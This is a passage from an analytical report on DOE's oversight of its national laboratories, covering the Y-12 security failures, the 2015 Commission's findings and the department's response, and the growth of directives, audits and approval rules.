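The inquiry also found causes unrelated to the assurance system. NNSA had hired the guards under a separate contract, so one company managed the alarms and cameras while another managed the people who responded to them. The guard company raised a large number of concerns about a new $85 million security project, but the other company's project manager deferred many of them. The project also took maintenance workers away from repairs. After NNSA told the plant in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard company stopped its nightly interior patrols.

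After the break-in, NNSA moved the guards under the main contractor, B&W Y-12. It also gave the company 30 days to explain why NNSA should not terminate its contract, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012).

Another failure at Y-12 followed within weeks. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a federal inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard official's vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Security Magazine reports that the Inspector General partly blamed NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to contractors. That explanation is weaker here than for the broken cameras, because the problem was older than the assurance system. In 2004, inspectors found that two Y-12 guards had seen test scenarios in advance, and inspectors also heard of improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s.

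### From one site's failure to a rule for all

Congress took up each of these failures. On June 22, 1999, four Senate committees held a joint hearing on the Rudman panel's findings, according to the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000). The hard drives provoked accusations in Congress the following year. A House subcommittee examined the management of Los Alamos on May 5, 2005, while the costs of the shutdown were still in dispute. Less than seven weeks after the Y-12 break-in, the House of Representatives held the hearing published as *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2012).

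In that position, a Secretary of Energy has to say whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. An order to every site answers that question, or at least shows that the department is taking it seriously, in a way that fixing the failed site alone does not. Such an order is also easy to issue, because the contracts already require contractors to follow the department's orders. The Deputy Secretary's order of July 2004 came 16 days after the report of the missing disks, when the department still believed that they existed. Waiting for the investigation would have spared other sites $13.2 million, but if the disks had been real and another site had then lost some, the department would have found the delay very hard to defend.

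A calm review of one laboratory can also lead to a proposed rule for every contractor. GAO found that Los Alamos had not properly tracked the cost of its shutdown, and recommended that the Secretary require all contractors to set up accounting codes for any future shutdown. The department generally agreed. The recommendation was sensible, because SLAC had also recently stopped work after an electrical accident, and Livermore had stopped work at its plutonium facility.

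The response to the Y-12 break-in was milder. NNSA began to assess physical security across the weapons complex, which let it look for similar weaknesses before deciding what other sites should do. It also reviewed why its system for overseeing contractors had missed the problems.

The government can instead penalize only the contractor at fault. NNSA did this when it refused to reimburse some of the university's costs in 2005, and again when it cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee after a waste-drum accident in 2014. But the Secretary still won't know whether other contractors' sites are safe, so officials have a reason to issue a general rule as well.

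### Unfair rules or failed trust

The complaint that the rules punished the innocent is most convincing for the measures of 1999 and 2000, which unclassified laboratories had to follow because of failures at a weapons laboratory whose secrets they did not hold. It is less convincing for the 2004 order, which applied only to sites that used the same kind of disks and might have had the same weakness. In 2009, inspectors at Y-12 found an unmarked hard drive that should have been controlled as secret, along with 332 discs and tapes that the plant may not have tracked properly. Other sites did have problems with classified media, and the 2004 order had evidently not fixed them.

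The rules also failed to stop the incidents at Los Alamos. In 2006, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) calls this the latest in a series of high-profile incidents over almost a decade. Laboratory officials had told GAO in 2005 that they attributed their safety and security problems to a long-standing belief among staff that the precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary, rather than to a shortage of rules or ignorance of them. More rules would probably have done little to change that belief, but staff who ignored the existing rules were also poor candidates for less supervision.

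Supporters of stronger federal control can point out that the department had already tried loosening it. In 1994, headquarters let Los Alamos and Sandia skip background checks on some foreign visitors to save money and reduce a backlog. The FBI and GAO later found that suspected foreign intelligence agents had entered the laboratories without officials knowing their backgrounds in advance. This is good evidence that the looser policy increased the risk, but it has little bearing on the 1999 case, because Lee was an employee and visitor checks would not have affected him.

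Y-12 is the strongest example in favor of federal oversight, since federal officials had the list of broken equipment but thought their new role prevented them from acting on it. The Inspector General concluded that the government should carefully consider its plans to reduce federal oversight of the weapons complex, especially security. Two years later, after Augustine's testimony to Congress, the watchdog group POGO took a similar view of NNSA in *Congress Slams Nuclear Agency for Recent Failures*. POGO hoped for stronger federal oversight, mainly because of delays and cost overruns on large construction projects.

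However, reliance on contractors did not make the failures at Y-12 inevitable. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas, also an NNSA site, classified cameras as critical and needed federal approval before substituting guards for broken equipment. NNSA officials said that similar sites usually repaired critical equipment within 24 hours, although the Inspector General did not check this.

In the mid-1990s, the laboratories were both overregulated and badly protected. The department was putting each one through hundreds of reviews a year, according to the Galvin task force. It was also relaxing its checks on foreign visitors, and budget cuts reduced guard forces by 40 to 50 percent. The amount of oversight is therefore a poor guide to whether it covered the right things, though both sides tend to treat oversight as a single quantity that the government can raise or lower.

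The two sides' recommendations differ less than their complaints. The chairman of the Commission on Science and Security wanted the department to protect a few "islands" of sensitive work well and stop trying to protect the whole "ocean" around them. The Inspector General asked for periodic in-depth reviews of contractors' security, focused on the greatest risks. Neither proposal requires federal approval of routine work. Even at Los Alamos, the 2004 review rated 89 percent of activities as low risk, although that is a share of activities, not of staff or spending.

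## The 2015 Commission's diagnosis and the department's reply

In January 2014, about eighteen months after the Y-12 break-in, Congress ordered a review of all 17 laboratories. Section 319 of that year's appropriations act required an outside commission to assess whether the laboratories' work matched the department's priorities, whether they duplicated one another, whether the system was the right size, and how well it supported other federal agencies. The commission also had to examine overhead costs, the effects of the department's oversight, and the money laboratories spend on research projects they choose themselves.

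The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories originally had a deadline of February 2015, according to its interim report. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, agreed to split the work into two phases. The first covered the laboratories' missions and strategic planning, and the second their operations and oversight. The final report of October 28, 2015 combined both phases and made 36 recommendations, with no dissent among the nine members.

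Moniz chose the Commission's members from a list of candidates drawn up by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Glauthier and Cohon's *Testimony* (2016) to a House subcommittee. TJ Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy, and Jared Cohon, a former university president, co-chaired the Commission. The other members were Norman Augustine, Wanda Austin, Charles Elachi, Paul Fleury, Susan Hockfield, Richard Meserve and Cherry Murray.

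The Commission visited every laboratory, interviewed staff at more than 100 offices inside and outside government, and heard 85 witnesses at monthly public meetings. It also collected figures on overhead, outside assessments and budget codes.

### Fault on both sides

The Galvin task force had put most of the blame on the government. Glauthier and colleagues also blamed the laboratories, and said that each side's behavior gave the other a reason to continue its own.

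Laboratories did not fully trust the department, so they did not disclose all their contacts with Congress and other agencies, reported emerging problems late, and quietly started work in new fields to establish themselves there. The department then stopped expecting them to be open about money, technical progress, safety or security, and imposed more milestones, tighter spending limits and more instructions about how to do the work. Because laboratories needed permission for more things, they had more to gain by not asking, and the concealment continued.

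That last step is partly an inference. The commissioners wrote that laboratories were secretive because they distrusted the department, and attributed some of that distrust to the box-checking that yearly evaluations encouraged. They did not claim to know which side started the distrust.

Pressure from Congress made the loop worse. After failures like those at Los Alamos, Congress tightened its budget controls and ordered more studies, and the department became more prescriptive with every contractor. A laboratory with a good record therefore had less reason to be open, because its treatment depended partly on what other laboratories did.

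The commissioners repeated a saying that virtually anyone in a long chain of approval could refuse a request but only the highest level could grant it. Officials at each level also added their own margin of safety, so the final decision could be more cautious than anyone intended.

If this account is right, cutting rules would not be enough, because laboratories would still have secrets and the next one to come out would probably bring the rules back. Both sides would have to change at about the same time, and whichever changed first would be taking a risk.

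### The annual operating plan

The Commission's main remedy was to give the laboratories more authority in exchange for more transparency. The department and each laboratory would agree on an annual plan of less than ten pages. As long as the laboratory kept to the plan and the law, it could carry out the work without further permission. In return, it would tell the department about its activities in advance, report on them as they proceeded, and discuss any new opportunity outside the plan.

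The commissioners suggested that a plan include:

- the main areas of work for the department, with general funding levels;
- the year's priorities, milestones and joint projects with other laboratories;
- work for other federal agencies and collaborations with businesses;
- activity at facilities open to outside researchers, and priorities for buildings and infrastructure;
- major changes in staffing, and any new initiatives.

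Laboratories had been least open about subjects such as new initiatives and work for other agencies, so the plan asked them to give up something of value.

The commissioners warned the department, with "NOT" in capitals, against turning the idea into another planning bureaucracy. They wanted a summary of existing documents. The nearest model was the much more detailed ten-year plan that each Office of Science laboratory updates annually. The new document would sit between a laboratory's long-term strategy and its yearly evaluation plan, and the department would not use it to grade past performance.

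Laboratories that had earned the department's trust would get more freedom, and the others would stay under heightened control. If a laboratory broke its side of the agreement, the department could withdraw some of the laboratory's authority or attach more frequent milestones to its funding until it improved. The commissioners wanted these penalties to match the severity of the problem and to apply only to the laboratory responsible.

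The plan's legal standing was a weak point. The commissioners described the plan as an agreement between trusting partners that would be more than an addendum to the operating contract, but the department's orders would still apply. Unless the department also changed the contract, a laboratory that relied on the plan and skipped a required approval could be in breach.

If a laboratory can lose its freedom by reporting a failure, it has a new reason to hide one. The department could counter this by punishing concealment much more heavily than failure. The Commission's terms allow that, since laboratories must be open in return for their freedom, but the department would have to choose to do it.

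### Where the relationship worked

The loop was worse at some laboratories than at others. Glauthier and Cohon told the House subcommittee that the Office of Science's laboratories generally had much better relations with the department than the others. The final report names Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven as two laboratories whose relations with their site offices and headquarters had become much stronger over the previous decade.

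Most of the work at these laboratories is unclassified and does not involve weapons. This probably makes it easier to oversee and accounts for some of the gap with the weapons laboratories. It does not explain why relations at Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven improved, unless their work also became much easier to oversee during those ten years. The timing of the improvement fits the better evaluations that the Office of Science began to adopt in 2004, but this is only suggestive evidence that the evaluations caused it.

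The Office of Science also had a planning process that the Commission wanted other offices to copy. Laboratory leaders set out a long-range vision, discussed it with the office, and settled on new research directions and the capabilities they would need. Outside scientists advised on priorities. This gave both sides a regular chance to raise disagreements about what the laboratory should do before they became disputes over individual approvals.

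The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only laboratory with federal staff, offers a rough comparison between contractor and government operation. The commissioners found that its research had not consistently matched that of the best other laboratories. They recommended separating its research from its much larger contracting business and considering whether a contractor should run the research.

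It is a poor test of contractor operation, however, because the director was also responsible for the contracting business, which would distract any research manager. The Commission's evidence also suggests a remedy that does not require a contractor. A collaboration with universities in the region, which ended the year before the report, had significantly improved research quality and productivity, as measured by journal publications.

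### Testimony and measurement

The Commission counted the assessments and budget codes the laboratories dealt with, but its main findings include no estimate of how much research the laboratories lost as a result. The claim that distrust was holding back performance rests mainly on interviews and testimony. Many of those witnesses worked under the oversight they were describing, and the laboratories supplied the lists of assessments.

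The Galvin report has the same weakness, but it is less severe here. The commissioners visited all 17 laboratories, spoke to federal officials as well as contractors, and reported misconduct by both.

Some of the Commission's other findings suggest that the damage was limited. It judged the laboratories' research to be of high quality and did not consider the laboratories inefficient overall. Overhead rates at the laboratories outside NNSA were comparable to those that universities negotiate with the government. Excellent laboratories may still be wasting time and money on unnecessary approvals. But Glauthier and Cohon told Congress that the department's relationship with the laboratories was "broken" and was inhibiting performance, even though by their own account the laboratories performed well.

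The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reviewed the report for Moniz in January 2016. Its *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016) endorsed the report as "a thorough recitation of a well-told story." The Commission seemed to conclude that the system was about the right size and suffered mainly from overregulation, but the board thought this would have been more convincing if the Commission had compared the current structure with very different ones. The criticism is fair, and Galvin's proposed corporation was one obvious candidate.

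The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories was also less independent than its status as an outside body suggests, because the head of the department under review had chosen its members. Austin led the Aerospace Corporation, which operates an FFRDC for another federal agency. Elachi directed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC managed by the California Institute of Technology, and the Commission held up that laboratory's contract as a model for fees. The research staff also came from an FFRDC, the Science and Technology Policy Institute. These people understood the FFRDC model well, but they also had reasons to think that it worked best when the sponsor left the operator alone.

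The Commission also cited the 2014 panel's findings on fees and the training of federal staff. Augustine had co-chaired that panel. The co-chairs of both panels appeared at the same House subcommittee hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *DOE for the 21st Century*, but the panels' agreement was weaker evidence than two separate investigations would have provided.

The finding that laboratories conceal things is more credible than the Commission's other findings because it reflects badly on the kind of organization several commissioners came from.

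### The watchdog's objection

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) rejected the Commission's advice for the weapons laboratories. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* reports, from the group's own database of contractor misconduct, that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had accounted for two-thirds of the laboratory system's financial penalties over the previous twenty years. Livermore alone had more than $81 million in fines. Sandia had repeatedly broken the law by using federal money to lobby the federal government.

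Senators raised similar doubts when Glauthier testified. Feinstein told him that asking for less oversight was a problem when NNSA had underestimated costs by billions of dollars. James Lankford of Oklahoma asked him to reconcile his calls for trust with reports of 76 thefts at Los Alamos that year.

The three weapons laboratories had a little under half of the system's staff in fiscal 2014. If that was typical of the period, their penalties per employee were slightly more than twice those of the other laboratories. This difference is real, but smaller than one might infer from their two-thirds share of the penalties. Weapons laboratories also have more rules to break and more inspectors, which may explain some of the difference.

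The penalties are also ambiguous evidence about oversight, because all of them came during decades when federal control was already heavy. POGO could argue that inspectors were catching serious misconduct and should continue. The laboratories' defenders could reply that so much inspection had evidently failed to prevent it.

The Commission's best answer is that it proposed more freedom for some laboratories than for others. A weapons laboratory that had not earned the department's trust would stay under tight control, and the proposal to replace departmental rules with ordinary standards excluded nuclear, highly hazardous and classified work. The department could be strict with Los Alamos without imposing the same controls on Brookhaven if it penalized only the laboratory at fault. POGO itself expected many of the recommendations to help the non-weapons laboratories, and it supported ending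 incentive award fees.

This answer deals with most of POGO's objection but leaves open how the department would know which laboratories to trust. The Commission wanted everyone to make "maximum use" of assessments by the laboratories and their site offices, with appropriate verification. POGO pointed out that GAO and the Inspector General had repeatedly found waste, fraud and abuse that local site offices had missed. Y-12 had shown how misleading favorable self-assessments can be. A laboratory that hid its problems well could earn more freedom under the Commission's scheme unless outsiders still inspected it often enough to find them.

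POGO had its own agenda too. While the Commission was still at work, POGO's *energy labs feel heat as their effectiveness is examined* argued that the 17 laboratories were redundant and that the government should consolidate them. The Commission instead recommended keeping the weapons laboratories' capabilities in separate, independent facilities. That dispute has little to do with how closely the government should supervise the laboratories.

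### The reply of February 2016

Moniz sent Congress the department's formal response in February 2016. He agreed that oversight had become increasingly transactional. Ambrose noted in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (2016) that the department described recent and planned actions without agreeing or disagreeing with each recommendation. Readers therefore have to infer its position on a particular point from what it promised to do.

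The response also contained comments from the advisory board and the council of laboratory directors, both of which supported the report's main arguments. The board complained that the Commission had set no timeline, and warned that bureaucratic interests would greatly delay even good proposals unless the Secretary intervened directly.

At Moniz's request, Glauthier and Cohon checked on progress later that year. They met officials at headquarters and revisited Livermore, Argonne, SLAC and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Glauthier (2016) reported what had changed in a letter to Moniz dated November 30. He had reason to encourage the department because he was assessing progress on his own recommendations, but he was frank about what was missing.

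| Commission's proposal | Department's reply, February 2016 | Glauthier's finding, November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the Office of Science's planning process to other offices | Accepted | Under way at NNSA and the applied laboratories |
| Let laboratories decide who attends conferences | Accepted | Problem largely resolved |
| Rely more on contractor assurance systems | Accepted | Highly variable, with little change at two sites |
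| Rotate staff between headquarters and laboratories | Pilot | Good marks in the first rounds |
| Let laboratories approve business collaborations | Pilot | Details still unsettled |
| Separate research from contracting at the National Energy Technology Laboratory | Integrate its internal and outside research | Reorganization under way to make research more visible |
| Create an independent standing body | Use existing committees | Unresolved |

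Most of the proposals the department accepted would extend or restore something familiar. The department also promised Congress a yearly report on the laboratories and delivered the first one, which it announced in *Energy Department Releases First-Ever State of the National Labs Report*. It also piloted a streamlined contract at SLAC. Murray, one of the commissioners, had meanwhile become director of the Office of Science and wanted to carry out reforms there, although that office had the fewest problems.

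The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories proposed splitting the National Energy Technology Laboratory, but the department kept it whole and promised more emphasis on research. The proposal had met local resistance before the final report. The West Virginia AFL-CIO, a union federation with 70,000 active members, agreed with many of the draft recommendations but called this one "off-base" in a letter included in the commission's *Summary of Written Public Comments* (2015). The commissioners tried to reassure critics by proposing that the research staff remain federal employees at first.

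The Commission proposed a standing body to track reforms and advise Congress, so that Congress would not need a new panel every time a problem came up. Nobody in the executive branch or the laboratories wanted it in that form. The advisory board preferred a group of the department's three under secretaries, reporting to the Secretary. Moniz chose to rely on the advisory board and other existing committees.

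Terry Michalske, the chair of the laboratory directors, wrote that they would not want such a body to become an intermediary between the laboratories, the department and Congress, according to Marshall's *Moniz lays out steps to fix 'broken' relationship with labs* (2016). Glauthier and Cohon replied that no existing body could give Congress independent advice. Glauthier later added that the separation of powers prevents Congress from making requests directly to the Secretary's advisory board. He suggested a small group at the National Academies, and the Academies' leaders were willing to explore the idea.

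### A year after the report

Glauthier found the most progress at the top. Joint working groups of federal and laboratory officials were revising policies together. A new department-wide policy statement gave authority over the laboratories to the officials in charge of programs, with site offices and headquarters specialists in a supporting role. But he thought too many people in those supporting jobs still believed they should make decisions for the laboratories.

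He was less sure that any of this had affected daily work. The annual operating plan, the Commission's main proposal, had not taken hold, and only a couple of pilot projects were using annual agreements to give laboratories more authority. He knew of no broad area in which program offices and laboratories were trying to agree more fully on the year's goals to give laboratories more flexibility in meeting them. Laboratories still needed approval for spending, milestones and other operational matters.

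One pilot, at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, did show how the trade could work. It covered the research that a laboratory funds from its own budget, where the Commission had objected to federal approval of each project. The laboratory and its program office agreed on the year's strategic areas and total funding. The laboratory then chose the projects and remained accountable for its choices. It could tell researchers about their awards early enough for them to start promptly when the fiscal year began, and it was considering making some awards throughout the year instead of all at once.

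This was a favorable case, because discretionary research at a renewable energy laboratory poses little security risk. It is still better evidence for the operating plan than the testimony was, because it shows which approval the department removed and which delay became shorter.

Glauthier worried most that the next administration, which would take office within two months, would reverse the progress. Much of it depended on Moniz's personal relationship with the laboratory directors, and the independent body that might have held his successor to the reforms did not exist.

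## How rules, audits and budget codes accumulated, and attempts to cut them

A secretary who gets on well with the laboratory directors can speed up approvals, but contracts, regulations and memoranda will still require those approvals after the secretary leaves. The 2015 Commission tried to count these requirements and trace their origins. Most of its evidence is in the technical second volume of its final report, by Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015).

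### From a departmental order to a contract obligation

A headquarters office that wants a rule, such as the office in charge of safety, drafts an order and usually attaches a contractor requirements document. A board of senior officials reviews the draft and releases it for comment across the department. Federal and laboratory employees enter their comments in an online system, and the Deputy Secretary approves the final text. The process should take about 150 days.

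Laboratories can object at this stage but have little power. They share one representative on the board, who has no vote. Coordinators at each laboratory may edit conflicting comments before passing them on, and the office that wants the rule ultimately decides which comments reach the person drafting it.

The approved order does not bind a contractor until it enters the operating contract, which takes four more steps:

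1. The department sends the requirements document to the contracting officer at the site office, who passes it to the laboratory's contract staff.
2. Specialists at the laboratory analyze how the rule would affect their work.
3. The two sides discuss whether to adopt the text as written or adapt it to the site.
4. They modify the contract, and the contractor starts to comply.

The discussion in step 3 is the laboratory's main protection, but it comes after the Deputy Secretary has approved the order. A site office that agrees to weaken the order takes on the risk if something goes wrong. Some sites have set up joint boards of federal and laboratory leaders that vote on whether to accept a requirement.

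A laboratory can also ask to follow an outside standard instead of a department order. Idaho, Pacific Northwest and Sandia have replaced the department's sustainability order with an international standard for environmental management. Many other laboratories are certified to the same standard, but most of them either never asked to replace the order or asked without success.

Negotiating these changes takes time even when the contract ends up the same. In the first half of 2015, NNSA asked Sandia to accept changes to 55 purchasing clauses and 14 directives. It also proposed replacing a personnel directive with two new clauses. Sandia's staff spent about 150 hours reviewing that one proposal, and the contract stayed as it was. That is very little time for a laboratory with thousands of employees, so the complaint only makes sense if it is about the total time spent on all such proposals.

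A single rule burdens a small laboratory more than a large one. Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia estimated that it would need a $75,000 consultant and two weeks of staff time to document and implement one fire protection standard. It ended up adding a full-time employee. Livermore estimated that an average contract modification takes about 35 full-time-equivalent employees, but this figure is hard to use because the Commission did not report what period it covers.

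### How many rules, and at which laboratories

In 2015, the department had 104 directives with requirements for contractors: 87 orders, 12 manuals, four guides and one notice. The safety office and NNSA had written 56 of them. The total had been rising since 1995 and rose faster in the 2000s, after Congress created NNSA. Glauthier and colleagues attribute the growth in safety and security rules to public scrutiny of the laboratories' performance in those areas.

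The number that applied varied widely between laboratories. The table compares each laboratory's number with the share of its buildings and other structures that the department classed as nuclear or radiological.

| Laboratory | Overseen by | Directives in the contract | Nuclear or radiological structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 97 | 8% |
| Idaho | Office of Nuclear Energy | 88 | 19% |
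| Sandia | NNSA | 85 | 1% |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 85 | 12% |
| Livermore | NNSA | 84 | 26% |
| Argonne | Office of Science | 78 | 24% |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 70 | 17% |
| Fermi | Office of Science | 51 | 0% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | 50 | 9% |
| SLAC | Office of Science | 41 | 17% |

The commissioners were broadly right that laboratories with riskier work had more requirements, but nuclear hazards explain only part of the pattern. Sandia had more than twice as many directives as SLAC, even though almost none of its structures were nuclear, compared with 17 percent of SLAC's. Some of this mismatch arises because the nuclear category covers everything from a test reactor to a building with small amounts of radioactive material. But classified work and NNSA's own rules are a more likely explanation for Sandia's high count.

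The Los Alamos and SLAC contracts had nearly the same number of clauses from the department's purchasing regulation, 60 and 61. The general purchasing rules applied to everyone, so directives accounted for most of the difference between the two contracts. The commissioners singled out one of the general clauses as too prescriptive. It requires vending machines to accept and dispense $1 coins, and requires signs stating that they do.

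These counts are only a rough guide to the burden because one order can contain many requirements. They also leave out rules issued in other forms. In 2015, the department had 49 acquisition letters in force, and NNSA had 19 policies and supplements of its own. Memoranda from the Secretary could also bind everyone without becoming directives.

Old rules rarely expired. The department was supposed to recertify each order every four years, but it had missed that deadline for 60 of the 87 orders, some dating back to 1992. The office that wrote an order could put off the review indefinitely. The director of the Office of Management could cancel an overdue order but rarely did. Officials considered making rules expire automatically, but some feared losing long-standing safety rules.

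Some rules had become obsolete as a result, and they cost money without making anyone safer. The clearest cases are in the department's 2006 worker safety regulation. It requires the 2005 edition of the National Electrical Code, which the publishers had updated three times by 2015, so a contractor that wired a building to the current code was technically breaking the department's rule. The regulation also requires a 2004 edition of the code for boilers and pressure vessels, although manufacturers no longer build to it.

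It is harder to say whether the growth in rules as a whole was worthwhile. Glauthier and colleagues found no significant fall in recorded safety incidents at the weapons laboratories after safety requirements began to multiply in the early 2000s. But this comparison can't show what would have happened without the new rules. The recorded incidents were also mostly ordinary workplace ones, while many nuclear rules exist to prevent rare disasters.

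Some evidence suggests that the department's rules could be useful. Officials at Lawrence Berkeley told the commissioners that the University of California had voluntarily applied some of the department's construction safety rules to its own campus buildings. The university presumably thought those rules were worth their cost.

### How voluntary guides become mandatory

The department also publishes guides, handbooks and technical standards that describe acceptable ways to meet a requirement. In principle, a contractor may choose another way, but an order can remove that choice by citing a technical standard as a requirement. As of 2015, orders had done this with 21 of the 173 active standards. Contracts can also incorporate guides directly.

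Contractors often follow a guide even when nobody has made it mandatory. They and their federal overseers regard it as the department's preferred method. A contractor that follows the guide has little to explain to an inspector, while one that uses a cheaper method has to prove that it is just as good and takes the blame if it fails. Following the guide is usually safer for the contractor's managers, even when the other method would be better for the laboratory.

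A 2010 dispute shows how unclear the status of such a document can be. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that advises the Secretary on the safety of weapons sites, warned that NNSA was departing from a technical standard for analyzing accidents and recommended a plan to bring potential radiation exposures within the standard's limits. The department replied that the standard offered an overall approach and was not "a prescriptive item-by-item requirements document." NNSA argued that several layers of controls provided enough protection at the few facilities that might exceed the limits.

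The board's reading was defensible, because operating contracts cited the standard and a federal regulation referred to it. NNSA's reply was unusual, because secretaries had accepted all of the board's formal recommendations, attaching conditions to only three. The board had issued fewer than 1.5 recommendations a year on average since 1995, so its reputation for generating rules probably comes as much from the department's reactions as from the board's own demands.

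### Conference approval after 2011

The rules on attending conferences are a good example of how a requirement spreads, because they had nothing to do with safety or secrecy. In November 2011, President Obama signed an executive order to cut spending on travel and other items. In 2012, the White House budget office sent instructions to all federal agencies, and the Deputy Secretary of Energy applied them by letter to the department and its contractors.

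The department never issued an order on conferences, so the new rules were not subject to review boards and comment periods and are not included in the count of 104 directives.

Laboratories had to record planned attendance and send requests through several layers of approval. If the department's total travel costs for one conference exceeded $100,000, the Deputy Secretary had to approve the spending. Above $500,000, the Secretary had to grant a waiver. Because the limits applied to the whole department, a large scientific meeting could reach them quickly. At $2,000 per trip, 51 travelers from all the laboratories combined would have required the Deputy Secretary's approval.

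Staff complained about the rules at every laboratory the commissioners visited. Researchers turned down invitations to speak because they did not know whether they would be allowed to go. Some laboratories did not submit requests that would need a senior official's approval. The policy was meant to save money, but it made some trips more expensive because travelers who got approval shortly before a conference paid more for registration, flights and hotels.

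The attendance figures are less clear than the complaints. Six laboratories gave the commissioners numbers for 2009 and 2014:

| Laboratory | Attendees, 2009 | Attendees, 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 387 | 917 | +137% |
| Argonne | 1,969 | 3,541 | +80% |
| Thomas Jefferson | 506 | 706 | +40% |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 290 | 264 | −9% |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | 669 | 453 | −32% |
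| Savannah River | 900 | 567 | −37% |

Total attendance rose by 37 percent, although it fell at three of the six laboratories. Research budgets also changed over those years, and the figures leave out people who never applied. None of the six is a weapons laboratory. GAO studied the weapons laboratories separately and could not tell how much of the change in attendance was due to the policy, because the data were incomplete and Congress had cut budgets in the same period. There is therefore much better evidence that the process was slow and irritating than that it stopped scientists from attending.

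The department later created a faster process for recurring conferences. By October 2015, it had also revised its guidance to give laboratories more autonomy, which Glauthier and colleagues welcomed. A year later, Glauthier considered the problem largely resolved. Reaching that point took five years from the executive order, even though the rule protected no secrets and every laboratory disliked it.

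### Audits and budget codes

New requirements also create work for auditors, who check whether a laboratory complies with its contract. If they find a problem, the department may respond with another requirement.

Glauthier and colleagues asked all 17 laboratories to list the outside assessments open during fiscal 2014. The totals ranged from four to more than 300 per laboratory. The assessors included site offices, the department's Inspector General and its safety and security inspectors, GAO, the nuclear safety board, state authorities and certification bodies. The count excluded scientific reviews by the program offices.

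Laboratories defined an assessment in different ways, so the commissioners interviewed staff as well as looking at the totals. They found duplicate or burdensome assessments at several laboratories but considered the problem serious at only a few. The Galvin task force had made a broader complaint, reporting hundreds of reviews a year at each laboratory. The two groups counted different things at different sets of laboratories, so the difference doesn't show that auditing had declined.

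The number of outside audits also understates the amount of checking, because laboratories assess themselves too. At the weapons laboratories, almost half of these internal assessments were required. At the other laboratories, most came from the laboratory's own management practices.

Data calls, or requests for information, added to the laboratories' work. Long requests often arrived before anyone had checked whether they were necessary or whether the department already had the information. The commissioners wanted a single point of control for such requests.

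The department can add detail that Congress did not ask for, most clearly in budgets. For weapons funding in 2014, the 2015 Commission counted 70 program lines fixed by Congress and 1,278 finer control points set by the program office, or about 18 for every line. A program manager may want this detail to see what each task costs. But a laboratory may have to ask permission to move leftover money from one category to another that is short, even when Congress has no objection.

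The commissioners recommended fewer budget categories, larger installments and fewer milestones. They also thought laboratories should often be able to move funds by notifying the department instead of waiting for approval. The summary of this advice contains no exception for nuclear or classified work, so weapons laboratories could have benefited from it as much as the others.

### Recommendation 7 and its exception

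The Commission's advice on rules was more restrictive. Its Recommendation 7 has three sentences. The department should give laboratories and contractors authority to operate "with more discretion whenever possible." It should let laboratories use "Federal, State, and national standards in place of DOE requirements," but only for "non-nuclear, non-high-hazard, unclassified activities." It should also "review and minimize approval processes." (The executive summary has "industry standards" where the recommendation has "national standards.")

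Only the sentence about replacing rules contains the exception, but it is also the only one that describes a specific change. An activity has to meet all three conditions to qualify, so unclassified work with dangerous chemicals would not qualify, and neither would harmless work on a classified computer.

The commissioners' reasoning rested partly on their finding that many departmental requirements added little or no value, except in nuclear, hazardous or classified work, where outside standards might not exist. For example, the national fire code still applies to an office building if the department drops its own fire rules, but there may be no outside standard to replace a departmental rule on handling plutonium.

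This argument is weaker for classified work. The government already had a security manual for private companies that handle classified information, and the Kansas City weapons plant had based its security standard on that manual. The exception for classified work therefore probably reflects fear of another security failure as well as a shortage of alternatives.

The exception applies to activities, not whole laboratories, so payroll at Los Alamos could presumably fall outside it. But the exception could still cover much of a weapons laboratory's research. About 99 percent of Sandia's structures are neither nuclear nor radiological, yet any classified work inside them would remain under the department's own rules.

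### Attempts to cut the rules

The department had been trying to reduce its requirements since the 1990s. One plan was to hand safety regulation at the Office of Science laboratories to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulate private industry. Both agencies ran pilots at several laboratories. New leaders at the department then dropped the idea, saying the transition would cost too much.

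The department reviewed its safety and security directives from 2010 to 2012. The numbers of guides, manuals and notices began to fall in 2010, while the number of orders stayed about the same. Glauthier and colleagues took this as a sign that the reforms had controlled the growth in requirements.

Some of the decline came from combining documents. The department was phasing out manuals by attaching them to other directives, and its safety and security review reduced the number of documents partly by merging them, so a contractor could have fewer documents to read but just as many requirements to meet. The commissioners could not tell whether the reforms had eliminated low-value requirements.

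Other attempts stopped before they could change much. Mission First, a reform that began in 2012, had working groups on governance, finance and contracts and a three-year plan. The break-in at Y-12 stalled it, and the department canceled it in March 2013, after one year. In a related project, the weapons laboratories proposed revisions to requirements that went beyond federal, state and local regulations. The department acted on none of the proposals.

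The break-in had nothing to do with finance, but it helped end a reform that covered finance. A security incident can evidently stop the government from removing old rules as well as prompt it to write new ones.

In 2019, an NNSA report listed 91 burdensome requirements, 33 of them about security. The department or NNSA had made 72 percent of the 91, or about 66, and could repeal those without action by Congress or another agency. NNSA chose 16 of the 91 for review, which did not in itself remove them.

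The review may have come too late to affect the National Academies' 2020 finding that few staff felt less burdened, even though relations with NNSA had improved. Better relations can also make disagreements easier to settle without removing any forms or approvals.

### The revised directives of August 2026

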